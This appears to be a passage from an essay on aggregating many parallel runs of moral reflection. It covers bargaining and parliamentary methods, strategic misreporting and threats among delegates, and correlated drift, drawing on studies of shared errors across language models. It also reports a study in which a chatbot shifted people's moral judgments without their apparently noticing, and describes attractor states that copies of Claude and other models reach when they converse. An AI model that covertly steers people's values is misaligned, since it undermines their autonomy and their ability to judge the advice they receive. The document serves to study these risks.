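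A bigger problem is that the result depends on which questions people settle together. If Anna's runs bargain about the savings and the house separately, each question has only two possible answers, and the groups want opposite ones. With the worst outcome for each group as the disagreement point, the product is highest for a lottery that gives strangers a 60% chance. Two such lotteries are worth 6 points to the first group and 4 to the second, although a trade could have given each group 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. If she treats the choices separately, each is settled by a coin toss, but treating them together allows a compromise that is nearly ideal by both of her theories. Nobody can bargain over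 every choice in a life at once, so somebody has to decide which choices to group together.

This is less troubling for runs than for Jenny, because the organisers have to write a list of closing questions anyway and can put everything Anna's will covers into one negotiation. A civilisation would find this harder, since its decision about other planets may be connected to almost everything else.

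The other problem concerns the reason for compromising. In another of their examples, James is unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals. Many people in his position want to divide their donation. The formula recommends dividing it, but by its standard, tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum is equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these people would be just as happy with the coin. If the two are right, the formula matches people's intuition about James only by accident.

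They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding up scores. They think the best reason to resist this conclusion is what philosophers call fanaticism: adding up scores can let a theory someone hardly believes determine how she lives, because the stakes are so high according to that theory. For example, someone who is nearly certain that insects feel nothing may still calculate that she ought to devote her life to them, because 10¹⁹ of them are alive. Multiplying a theory's scores does not by itself give the theory more influence over the Nash result.

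### A parliament of moral views

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had been developing another version of this idea, which Bostrom (2009) described in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support, then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up nearly everything else to get that.

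With ordinary voting, the egoists would have no reason to give the utilitarians anything, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord develop this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) and call the lottery "proportional chances voting". Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on different questions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.

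The lottery gives large parties a reason to negotiate. A party with 60 seats out of 100 would win every majority vote, but under the lottery it has a 40% chance of losing each one. In the example of the savings and the house, voting for their own favourites is worth 6 points to the majority and 4 to the minority, while the trade is worth 9 to each, so both should accept it. A small party also has bargaining power, because each vote it switches lowers the chance of an outcome that other parties fear.

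For views A, B and C, this lottery is the fallback in the second row of the table above. If all 100 delegates vote for the clinic, every party does better than it would by voting for its favourite. The A delegates can still hold out for a little more, for example by proposing that strangers get 8%.

Newberry and Ord test the approach on Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose lentil curry, because most delegates strongly object to the pie, those who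 count all animals also strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Their prediction is plausible, but they don't specify how strongly each delegate feels, and that could change the result.

They also argue that a parliament finds compromises that adding up scores would miss. Suppose two equally weighted views score one option 10 and 1, another 1 and 10, and a compromise 5 and 5. The compromise loses on added scores, and would lose whatever the weights. But delegates who care only about their average result would reject it too, because a fair lottery between the extremes is worth 5.5 to each side. They would accept a compromise worth 6 to each, but that also wins on added scores if the weights are nearly equal. For a parliament to choose the compromise worth 5, its delegates would have to dislike gambling, and the lottery alone doesn't explain why they would.

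Telling delegates that a lottery will decide, but then choosing the option with the most votes, is also risky. Suppose 30 delegates support an option that the other 70 think is terrible, and the 70 are split equally among seven options they consider about equally good. Because they believe in the lottery, the 70 see no point in uniting behind one of the seven, since the terrible option would have a 30% chance either way. The terrible option then wins with 30 votes to 10 for each of the others. A real lottery would not guarantee that result, but it would still choose the terrible option 30% of the time. It would be safer to tell the delegates that the option with the most votes wins and to protect minorities in some other way.

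Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that a parliament comparing three options in separate pairs may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. It can then make a series of decisions that every delegate thinks is worse than some other series. Settling everything in one session would solve this, but the session would be impossibly complicated.

### What the Moral Parliament Tool computes

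Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable donors, has built a working version called the Moral Parliament Tool. The user describes several worldviews by how much weight each gives to different kinds of beneficiaries, present and future people, preventing harm as opposed to creating benefits, different types of value, and risk. The tool combines these weights with a description of each charitable project to score the project under each worldview. The user then chooses how many delegates each worldview gets and which method turns the scores into a budget. The tool doesn't simulate speeches or deals between delegates.

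Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey of people in effective altruism to choose the mix of delegates for one parliament. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They considered nine projects, three each on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

| Method | How it decides | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Preventing global catastrophes |
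| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Adds up weighted scores | Shrimp welfare and risks from AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Eliminates the weakest project in turn | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Picks the budget that most delegates find good enough | Several projects in different areas |
| Moral Marketplace | Gives each worldview a share of the money to spend | The widest spread of projects |
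| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and looks for improvements | Nearly the same as Moral Marketplace |

The same delegates considered the same projects each time. The exact budgets depend on many debatable numbers, which Rethink Priorities' own staff found hard to agree on, but the broad pattern also appears in a different field. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues gave six worldviews equal representation in dividing a budget among five measures against COVID-19. Adding up scores gave the whole budget to research on a new vaccine, because two worldviews scored it so highly. The Borda count chose a campaign to promote existing vaccines, which every worldview ranked fairly high. Approval voting funded both, although only half of the delegates approved of the winning budget. The bargaining methods funded every measure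 except enforcing mask mandates, which no worldview valued much.

Bargaining was also less sensitive to the make-up of the parliament. When Clatterbuck and colleagues added delegates for the two worldviews that favoured vaccine research, nearly all the methods moved towards it, but under the bargaining methods the minorities still controlled part of the money. This may reassure organisers who are unsure how many runs to give each starting person.

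Nash bargaining in the tool stays close to the marketplace because each worldview's own share of the budget is the disagreement point. When every worldview has a project that suits it very well, there may be no deal that all of them prefer to spending their shares separately. In Anna's example, spending the shares separately gives 45% of the money to strangers, 35% to the sister and 20% to the clinic, and every party gains if they give it all to the clinic instead. But if the clinic were worth 0.4 to A and B instead of 0.6, no division would be better for everybody than separate shares, so bargaining would change nothing.

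Separate shares may be a reasonable result in themselves. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores an approach in which a person gives representatives of each moral theory resources in proportion to their credence in it, and the representatives then bargain. This is easy to apply to money but harder to apply to a decision such as whether humanity should ever leave the solar system, which can't be divided into shares.

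### When the delegates stand for runs

In all these proposals, the number of delegates usually represents how likely a person thinks each theory is. To convert a share of runs into a probability, someone would have to judge how reliable the runs were and how far they shared the same influences. A person who thinks Anna's values are under-defined may skip this step and treat the weights as a measure of how much of her possible self supports each view. Rethink Priorities' tool can accept either kind of weight, since the number of delegates can represent the importance of different stakeholders as well as credence.

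Each run could also send its own delegate. Two runs that ended in A may differ in what they would accept in place of A, and separate delegates could make separate deals. Newberry and Ord note that their method works without sorting delegates into parties. The organisers would then not have to decide which endpoints count as the same view, a decision that affected several of the voting rules.

People inside the runs can gain by lying about their scores, just as they can by lying about their rankings in a vote. Suppose failure gives everyone zero, and the A delegates claim that the clinic is worth only 0.3 to them instead of 0.6. The Nash formula then gives strangers 21% of the money instead of nothing, and the value of the result by A's true scores rises from 0.6 to 0.69. The organisers could keep the rule secret until the scores are in. They could also ask practical questions that reveal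 the scores indirectly, such as how large a gift to strangers would be as good as funding the clinic.

The belief in a lottery raises a similar difficulty. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know how their votes count. If the delegates are simulated people, somebody would have to deceive beings that may have moral status. If they are real people, they would find out sooner or later. The organisers could hold a real lottery, but then a view that one run in a hundred reached might decide the future of a civilisation. Calculating a bargain from the recorded scores avoids both problems, but nobody in the calculation can think of a new option. Someone had to understand both sides well enough to suggest the clinic. It would therefore make sense for a few copies to meet first and look for new options, and for all the runs to score the longer list afterwards.

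### Views that have no common scale

The Nash solution never compares one view's points with another's, so a delegate only needs to say how much better one outcome is than another according to the delegate's own view. This partly answers the objection that a person who believes in absolute duties and a person who counts pleasures have nothing to compare, so no formula can balance their interests.

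Some moral views don't provide even that. A rule that forbids all lying doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a lie, or whether a 10% risk of having to lie is acceptable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory treats risk in the standard way, by averaging over possible outcomes, and admit that this excludes some views. Rethink Priorities has the same trouble with duty-based theories, which may focus more on what is permissible than on amounts of value. The organisers could exclude the outcomes such a run forbids and limit bargaining to the rest. But if several runs forbid different things, nothing may remain. An absolute veto would also reward people for holding uncompromising views.

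Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback. If the will is extremely important according to the A runs and hardly matters according to the B runs, the formula can't take this difference into account when the will is the only question. With several questions it can partly do so, because the B delegates will gladly trade a matter they consider minor for one they care about, which is how the sister kept her house.

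### Threats

A party can also improve its position by making failure worse for the others. Suppose again that failure gives everyone zero, so the Nash formula gives all the money to the clinic. The A delegates announce that if the talks fail, they will spend the money on a lawsuit that ruins the sister and stops the clinic from ever opening. That would be worth −1 to B and C and still 0 to A. With this new disagreement point, the formula gives strangers about 24% of the money. The A delegates have offered no new argument, and if the threat works they never have to carry it out.

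In their 2025 essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that trade between moral views could save much of the value of the future, but they see threats as a serious danger. Powerful groups with different values might threaten to create whatever the others most hate. Even unsuccessful threats could be disastrous if a group carried them out to make its later threats credible.

Organisers of parallel runs are better placed than rival powers because they can fix the disagreement point before the talks and refuse to change it. In a parliament, they also need to stop delegates from threatening to vote for something horrible. They could limit the ballot to options that at least one run recommended before it knew there would be a negotiation, plus any compromise that all parties prefer to the disagreement point.

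These rules don't deal with a sincere extremist. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition under which a view with very little weight wins outright. Suppose a view has 1% of the weight, and the other view's supporters would lose 1 point by giving in to it completely. If they would lose more than 99 further points if bargaining failed, while the small view's supporters would lose no more from failure than from conceding, the formula selects the small view's preferred outcome. One run in a hundred could then decide the matter because the view reached by the other 99 would fare so badly if bargaining failed. Separately, Rethink Priorities used its tool to find that delegates who refused to trade some good for any amount of income had very little influence when the method took the median of the delegates' weights, but could have much more under approval voting or when scores were added.

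The best protection may be to choose a disagreement point that isn't terrible for anybody. If nearly all the runs reject an outcome, the organisers can rule it out as both a ballot option and the disagreement point before bargaining begins. Somebody still has to decide how many runs count as "nearly all", and an extremist whose favourite outcome is excluded can fairly complain that the others have settled the question by voting.

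### Compromise with a mistaken view

Bargaining gives every view some of what its supporters want, even if the view is mistaken. If 70 of 100 Athenian reflections led to the conclusion that slavery must end and 30 did not, a bargain might free only children born after a certain date. People already enslaved would then stay enslaved to accommodate a view that is mistaken if the 70 are right.

The organisers can reduce the problem by looking for errors before anyone bargains. Some of the 30 runs may depend on a false belief about what freed slaves would do, and the people in those runs can check the belief and reconsider. When the remaining disagreement is purely moral, nobody outside the runs can identify the mistaken side. Giving several views some influence then protects against the mistaken one deciding everything. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025)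 makes this argument about whole societies. If everyone has a say, society is less likely to be governed entirely by a wrong moral theory and lose all potential value as a result.

Insurance makes sense for dividing money, where a quarter of the budget may do a quarter of the good. It makes less sense if most of the value requires getting one thing exactly right, because a compromise could then miss it by every view's standards. Someone who believes in moral truth may also think that bargaining is the wrong response to conflicting evidence. When two thermometers disagree, we check them and decide how much to trust each. On that view, the organisers should turn the runs into probabilities before considering how to act on them. If Anna's values are under-defined, however, there may be no correct answer to find, and a settlement between her possible selves is easier to defend.

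A bargain protects only people who have a delegate or whom some delegate cares about. If free men in Athens did all hundred reflections, the enslaved people there would have no delegate to refuse a gradual abolition, even though they would suffer most of the harm from the delay.

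## Why correlated drift defeats the comparison

Measuring endpoints and combining them both rely on differences between runs. Correlated drift happens when a common cause moves many runs away from sound values in the same way, so it doesn't create such differences. A hundred Athenians all defending slavery are an extreme case, but a modest bias that nobody would notice in a single run has the same effect.

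### A model of drift

Suppose each of Anna's runs ends with a share of the money for strangers, and the sound share is 60%. All her copies use the same AI adviser, whose phrasing slightly favours family and lowers the share by 15 points every time. Three runs also have separate accidents that shift their results by +5, −10 and +5 points, so they end at 50%, 35% and 50%. With an unbiased adviser they would have ended at 65%, 50% and 65%. In both cases two runs agree and the third is 15 points lower, so Anna can't tell from the differences between her endpoints which adviser she had.

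In general:

endpoint = sound answer + D + individual drift

D is the common drift, which is the same for every run in the set, while individual drift differs from run to run. Before the runs begin, nobody knows how large D will be or which way it will point. Let τ² be its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and σ² the variance of individual drift. If both kinds of drift are zero on average and unrelated to each other, the error in the average of n runs has variance

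τ² + σ²/n

More runs shrink only the second term, because individual accidents tend to cancel out but D doesn't. Subtracting one endpoint from another removes both the sound answer and D, so the spread between runs reveals σ² but not τ².

For example, if common drift is typically 10 points (τ = 10) and individual drift is typically 20 points (σ = 20), the typical error of one run is √(100 + 400), or about 22 points. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to √(100 + 4), or about 10.2 points. But an organiser who knows only the spread will calculate 20/√100 = 2 points and overstate the precision by a factor of about five. With 10,000 runs, the calculated error falls to 0.2 points, while the real error is still about 10.

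The share of the variance that comes from common drift is ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 0.2 here. It is also the correlation between the errors of any two runs. The effective number of runs is how many independent runs would give as accurate an average as the correlated ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish set it out in 1965. At ρ = 0.2, 100 runs are equivalent to about 4.8 independent runs, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/ρ = 5.

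| ρ | 10 runs count for | 100 runs count for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A low effective number doesn't always mean a bad result. If Anna's copies became more careful and individual drift fell from 20 points to 5, ρ would rise to 0.8 and 100 runs would count for only 1.2, but the average would be slightly more accurate. The effective number measures how much the organisers gain by adding runs to the first one, and they gain less when each run has less individual drift to average out.

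### What counts as drift

The model requires a sound answer to drift away from. For a moral realist, this is the true answer. For Gloor, it is where people would end up if they reflected in the way they most endorse, and D includes the effect of traps such as his irresistible sweet. A weaker standard is also enough, under which a result is sound if the people who began the reflection would accept it once they understood how it came about. Anna, for example, would probably not accept a will that favoured her sister once she learned that the reason was an adviser's choice of adjectives.

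Defining whatever all the runs agree on as sound would rule out common drift, but it would also rule out any objection to a unanimous result, even if the same influence had changed every copy's values.

If Anna's values are under-defined, there may be a range of sound answers, and some of the spread between runs is then legitimate. Common drift can still move the whole range. The model also simplifies by giving every run the same D. A copy who distrusts the adviser may drift less than the others. That difference will appear in the spread, where the organisers may notice it, but drift that affects every copy equally will not, which makes it the main danger.

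### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the organisers think there is a 30% chance of common drift, meaning that something has pulled all the runs off course. They expect near-unanimity 80% of the time if the reflection is sound and 60% of the time if there is common drift. Out of 1,000 such projects, 700 would be sound, and 560 of those would end in near-unanimity. The other 300 would have common drift, and 180 of those would end in near-unanimity. So if the organisers see near-unanimity, the probability of common drift is 180 out of 740, or about 24%, which is only six percentage points below their initial estimate.

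The calculation depends on how often drift produces agreement, and 60% may be too low. A powerful trap could catch nearly everyone, including people whom sound reflection would have left divided. If drift leads to near-unanimity 95% of the time, the probability of drift rises from 30% to 34%, so agreement should make the organisers trust the runs less. Extra runs don't help much in either case, because they make it more certain that the runs agree, which is likely with or without drift.

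Voting and bargaining don't remove drift that all the reflections share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that with many rules for combining numbers, shifting every input by the same amount shifts the result by that amount. The mean, the median and averages that ignore extreme values all work this way, so drift common to every input appears in full in the result.

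Votes can do worse, since a small shift may change the winner. Suppose that, without an adviser, 60 runs out of 100 would give strangers more than half the money, and 25 of those would give them between 50% and 65%. If an adviser lowers the strangers' share by 15 points in every run, those 25 switch sides and the sister's supporters win by 65 to 35. In a bargain, two equally strong delegates who would have asked for 80% and 40% might have settled on 60%. With the same adviser, they ask for 65% and 25% and settle on 45%. Each makes a fair concession, but the adviser has distorted both of their starting positions.

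Requiring 80% of runs to agree before an irreversible decision protects against scattered runs, because they rarely reach that majority. It protects much less against drift that the runs share, which may be one of the easiest ways for them to reach 80%.

### Causes that all the runs can share

The most obvious common cause is the human brain. Carlsmith gives an example, from Carl Shulman, of machines that produce bliss. People who regularly spend time in them come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward. Every run that includes such a machine might then end with the same conviction, whatever the person first believed or read. It is hard to say whether these people have discovered how good bliss is or have become addicted. Carlsmith points out that the reward doesn't differ in kind from what people get from travel or romantic love.

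A shared reading list is another source of correlated drift, since changing the order of the texts can't fill a gap in all of them. Closing questions can have a similar effect, because a misleading question misleads everyone who answers it.

Selection among arguments may be a more serious cause, because it happens even with a perfect reading list. Over a long reflection, people meet thousands of arguments and keep the ones they find most convincing. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness is its soundness plus its mere appeal, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The most convincing of a thousand arguments will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness, and on average half of that lead comes from appeal. If all the runs cover the same thousand arguments, they may well all settle on the same one. A longer search would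 improve the result but not remove the problem, because it would find an argument that is both sounder and more appealing.

In an extreme version that Carlsmith describes, some possible idea might take over every copy of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take, and still be in some sense wrong. He notes the objection that if fully informed minds can value anything at all, some of them should be able to resist. This is less reassuring when the minds are copies of one person, because they share his weaknesses as well as his information.

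An AI adviser is a more ordinary risk. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how far a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments. They asked 53 young adults to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their judgment, and had neutral conversations about four others. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

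Among the 26 people for whom the researchers could compare both directions, the ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. After neutral conversations, ratings stayed at about 5.4. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, though the evidence is only indirect.

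The chatbot always argued towards the middle, so chance could have produced some of the change. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate the same acts again. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. The study was also small, and changes in how severely people wanted to punish the acts were much less consistent.

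The most worrying result for parallel runs is that the gap between the harsh and mild ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. A single adviser, told to push towards the middle, made moral judgments more alike. An ordinary adviser has no such instructions and presumably pushes less hard, but it might talk to each copy of Anna for years.

### Shared errors in language models

If language models stand in for people, the model becomes another common cause of drift. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

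Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models in general, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing those two models would therefore have given an organiser almost no variety.

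Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. Runs that grade each other's legitimacy would have the same weakness.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effective number of independent agents in a group. Models answered two-choice questions based on common misconceptions. Errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies count for about 1.4 independent ones. Across four different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents count for about 2.2.

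Copies of one model also bet on the answers in a market, where the price combines the traders' opinions. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70% of the time. The questions may exaggerate the problem, since models that learned from the same text probably picked up the same misconceptions.

Part of the correlation came from preference training, in which developers train a model towards the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. In one model this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. The larger version also became more accurate, rising from 68% to 78%. Preference training makes a model a more pleasant adviser, but it may also make its copies more likely to be wrong together.

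In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at about 1.3, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. About 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models with that correlation.

Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the 0.2 in Anna's example is not an extreme assumption, at least if moral errors resemble forecasting errors. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had been overconfident on much the same topics as the models. This suggests that the models learned their biases from people. If so, adding people to a set of simulated runs might not expose those biases. But the comparison covers only five topics, and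 the pattern disappeared in later forecasts.

A vote among many models can also do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have known when to trust the minority without the answer key.

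Some of these errors came from flawed questions. According to Manrique and colleagues, a few of the hardest asked about a legal document that the models didn't have, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Fortuna and Bertalanič's study comes closest to the drift model. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only roughly estimate. For each model and question, they separated the average error, which all of the model's answers share, from the variation around that average. The shared part made up 90.6% of the variance (the median across models), so 30 answers from one model count for about as much as 1.1 independent answers. Combining 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Independent answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

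| Source | What the formula compares | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents from different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Spiro | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

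Discussion made the answers more alike without making them much better. In teams of five, agents saw their teammates' answers and revised their own twice. Disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, while the shared part of the error changed by less than 1%. An organiser who saw only the growing agreement might have thought the teams were getting closer to the truth. In a separate experiment, agents that revised alone came to disagree more but improved about as much as those that saw each other's answers.

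A less obvious result matters more for ethics. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected the answers in several batches. When they took one question at a time and measured each answer against the question's average in the same batch, teammates' errors had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03). Measured against the question's average over all batches, the errors correlated at up to 0.65, but that was because the prompt for some models had differed between batches. Within a batch, the answers to a question looked like independent draws, and in one sense they were. The correlation of 0.91 appeared only when they compared errors across hundreds of questions with known answers. This is how D cancels in practice. Anna has one will to write and no answer key, so even if her runs were as correlated as these, their endpoints would look independent.

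None of these figures is an estimate of ρ for moral reflection. Most of the models are out of date, and the tasks were short factual questions. People who reflect on ethics for years may differ from one another far more than copies of a chatbot do. But forecasters and lawyers eventually discover many of their mistakes, while people who share a moral mistake may never discover it. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

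### An endpoint that copies of Claude share

Conversations between copies of one model come closer to open-ended reflection, because nobody sets them a question with a right answer. In tests that Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length and turned to poetic or spiritual language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many had also turned into Sanskrit, emoji or blank space by then, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

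Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained the model towards it. Within 50 turns, it appeared even in about 13% of tests that gave the model a specific task, including some harmful ones. Ko and Geiping cite one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every turn strengthened a tendency by 5%, it would be about four times as strong after 30 turns and nearly 19 times as strong after 60. So a leaning too slight to notice in one answer could determine where every conversation ends.

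If these conversations had been parallel moral reflections, the organisers would have seen strong convergence and might have taken it for a discovery. Asking the participants wouldn't have shown whether it was one. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, it described the state as positive and joyful, if there was any experience there, and concluded that such conversations should continue. As Carlsmith argues, people who have been through a process can easily approve of it, however bad it was. The endpoint also depended on the stopping rule. Copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other, typically before reaching the spiritual stage.

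Later work shows that different models have different endpoints. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, notes on 200 conversations for each of several Claude models, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%). According to the 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to build things. In one exchange, they reached version 3.1 of a "Growth Contract", with each waiting for the other to supply personal details that neither had.

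Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether the topic makes a difference. Two copies of a model debated one of 20 controversial issues for 20 turns, one for and one against. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. The conversations began in much the same region and ended in regions that depended on the model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them. (Their score for how far apart the regions lie is weaker evidence, since it would exceed their threshold of 1 even for two identical groups.)

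When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was hard to move and drew other models towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A mixed group of simulated reflectors may therefore end up with the views that the member hardest to move would have reached alone. But their measure captures style as well as opinion, so two models that came to sound alike may still have disagreed.

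Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen reported in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) that the spiritual endpoint isn't unique to Claude. They ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. Four models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B) reached it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. They suggest that the endpoint comes from the dynamics of conversation and not from any particular model, but the three exceptions, one of them also made by Anthropic, show that the model matters too.

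The conversations also led several models to express more agreement with moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a person's standpoint or culture, although nobody had given them a moral question to discuss. This happened whether or not a conversation reached the spiritual endpoint. An observer who saw only the final answers could have reported that models from several companies had independently moved towards relativism after long discussion.

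It is unclear whether the spiritual endpoint is good, bad or meaningless. The models gave safer answers to dangerous requests after these conversations, and the improvement was larger when a conversation had reached the spiritual stage. But the conversations that reached it came mostly from different models than those that didn't, so differences between the models may explain the larger improvement. DeepSeek also gave safer answers after a conversation about arithmetic. Lopez-Sola and colleagues are therefore cautious about attributing the improvement to the spiritual content.

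Agreement among four companies' models doesn't settle whether the endpoint is good either. It makes it less likely that a quirk of one company's training explains the endpoint, but all four models learned from large amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same. That writing may now include the transcripts Anthropic published in 2025.

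## Making the runs less alike and testing for correlated drift

Making the runs more varied reduces common drift only if it changes whatever causes the drift. Suppose the organisers worry that Anna's runs have drifted together, so they replace most of her copies with simulations of Ben, Chloe, David and Elif. If one language model plays all five people, every run still depends on that model's tendencies. An AI adviser with a slight bias towards family will also still influence every run if it helps all five.

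In the earlier example, common drift was typically 10 points, a variance of 100. Suppose the adviser accounts for 64 of that and everything else the runs share accounts for 36. The average of 100 runs then has a typical error of 10.2 points. If ten advisers with unrelated biases each help with ten runs instead, the advisers' contribution to the variance falls from 64 to 6.4, and the typical error falls to 6.8 points. The spread between runs with different advisers rises slightly, from 20 points to 21.5, because drift that was hidden when every run had the same adviser now shows up as disagreement.

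The organisers can vary several things at this level:

| What varies | Example | What the runs may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of mind | People as well as language models | Models learn from what people have written |
| Adviser | A human teacher, an AI or nobody | Advisers may have read the same books |
| Institution | A university, a monastery or a jury | All of them may reward agreement with colleagues |
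| Sources | Reading lists by people who disagree, or a year of work in a hospital | Some people's experiences may appear in none of them |
| Method of ethics | Reflective equilibrium, deduction from axioms or moral training by practice | The axioms may come from the same intuitions |

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes have different causes. The models may still make much the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with those from Google and Writer.

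### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tested a similar idea, called N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, the majority answer should be wrong about three times in a million.

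In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed at once.

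Some mistakes are easy for anyone to make. The programs sometimes had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer forgot that, seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in opposite directions as well as in the same direction. About half the faults occurred in two or more programs. In the first analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so distance and isolation hadn't prevented them. Similarly, people reflecting in different countries could all forget the interests of those not yet born.

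Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments had similar results. It also notes that voting still helped. Groups of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

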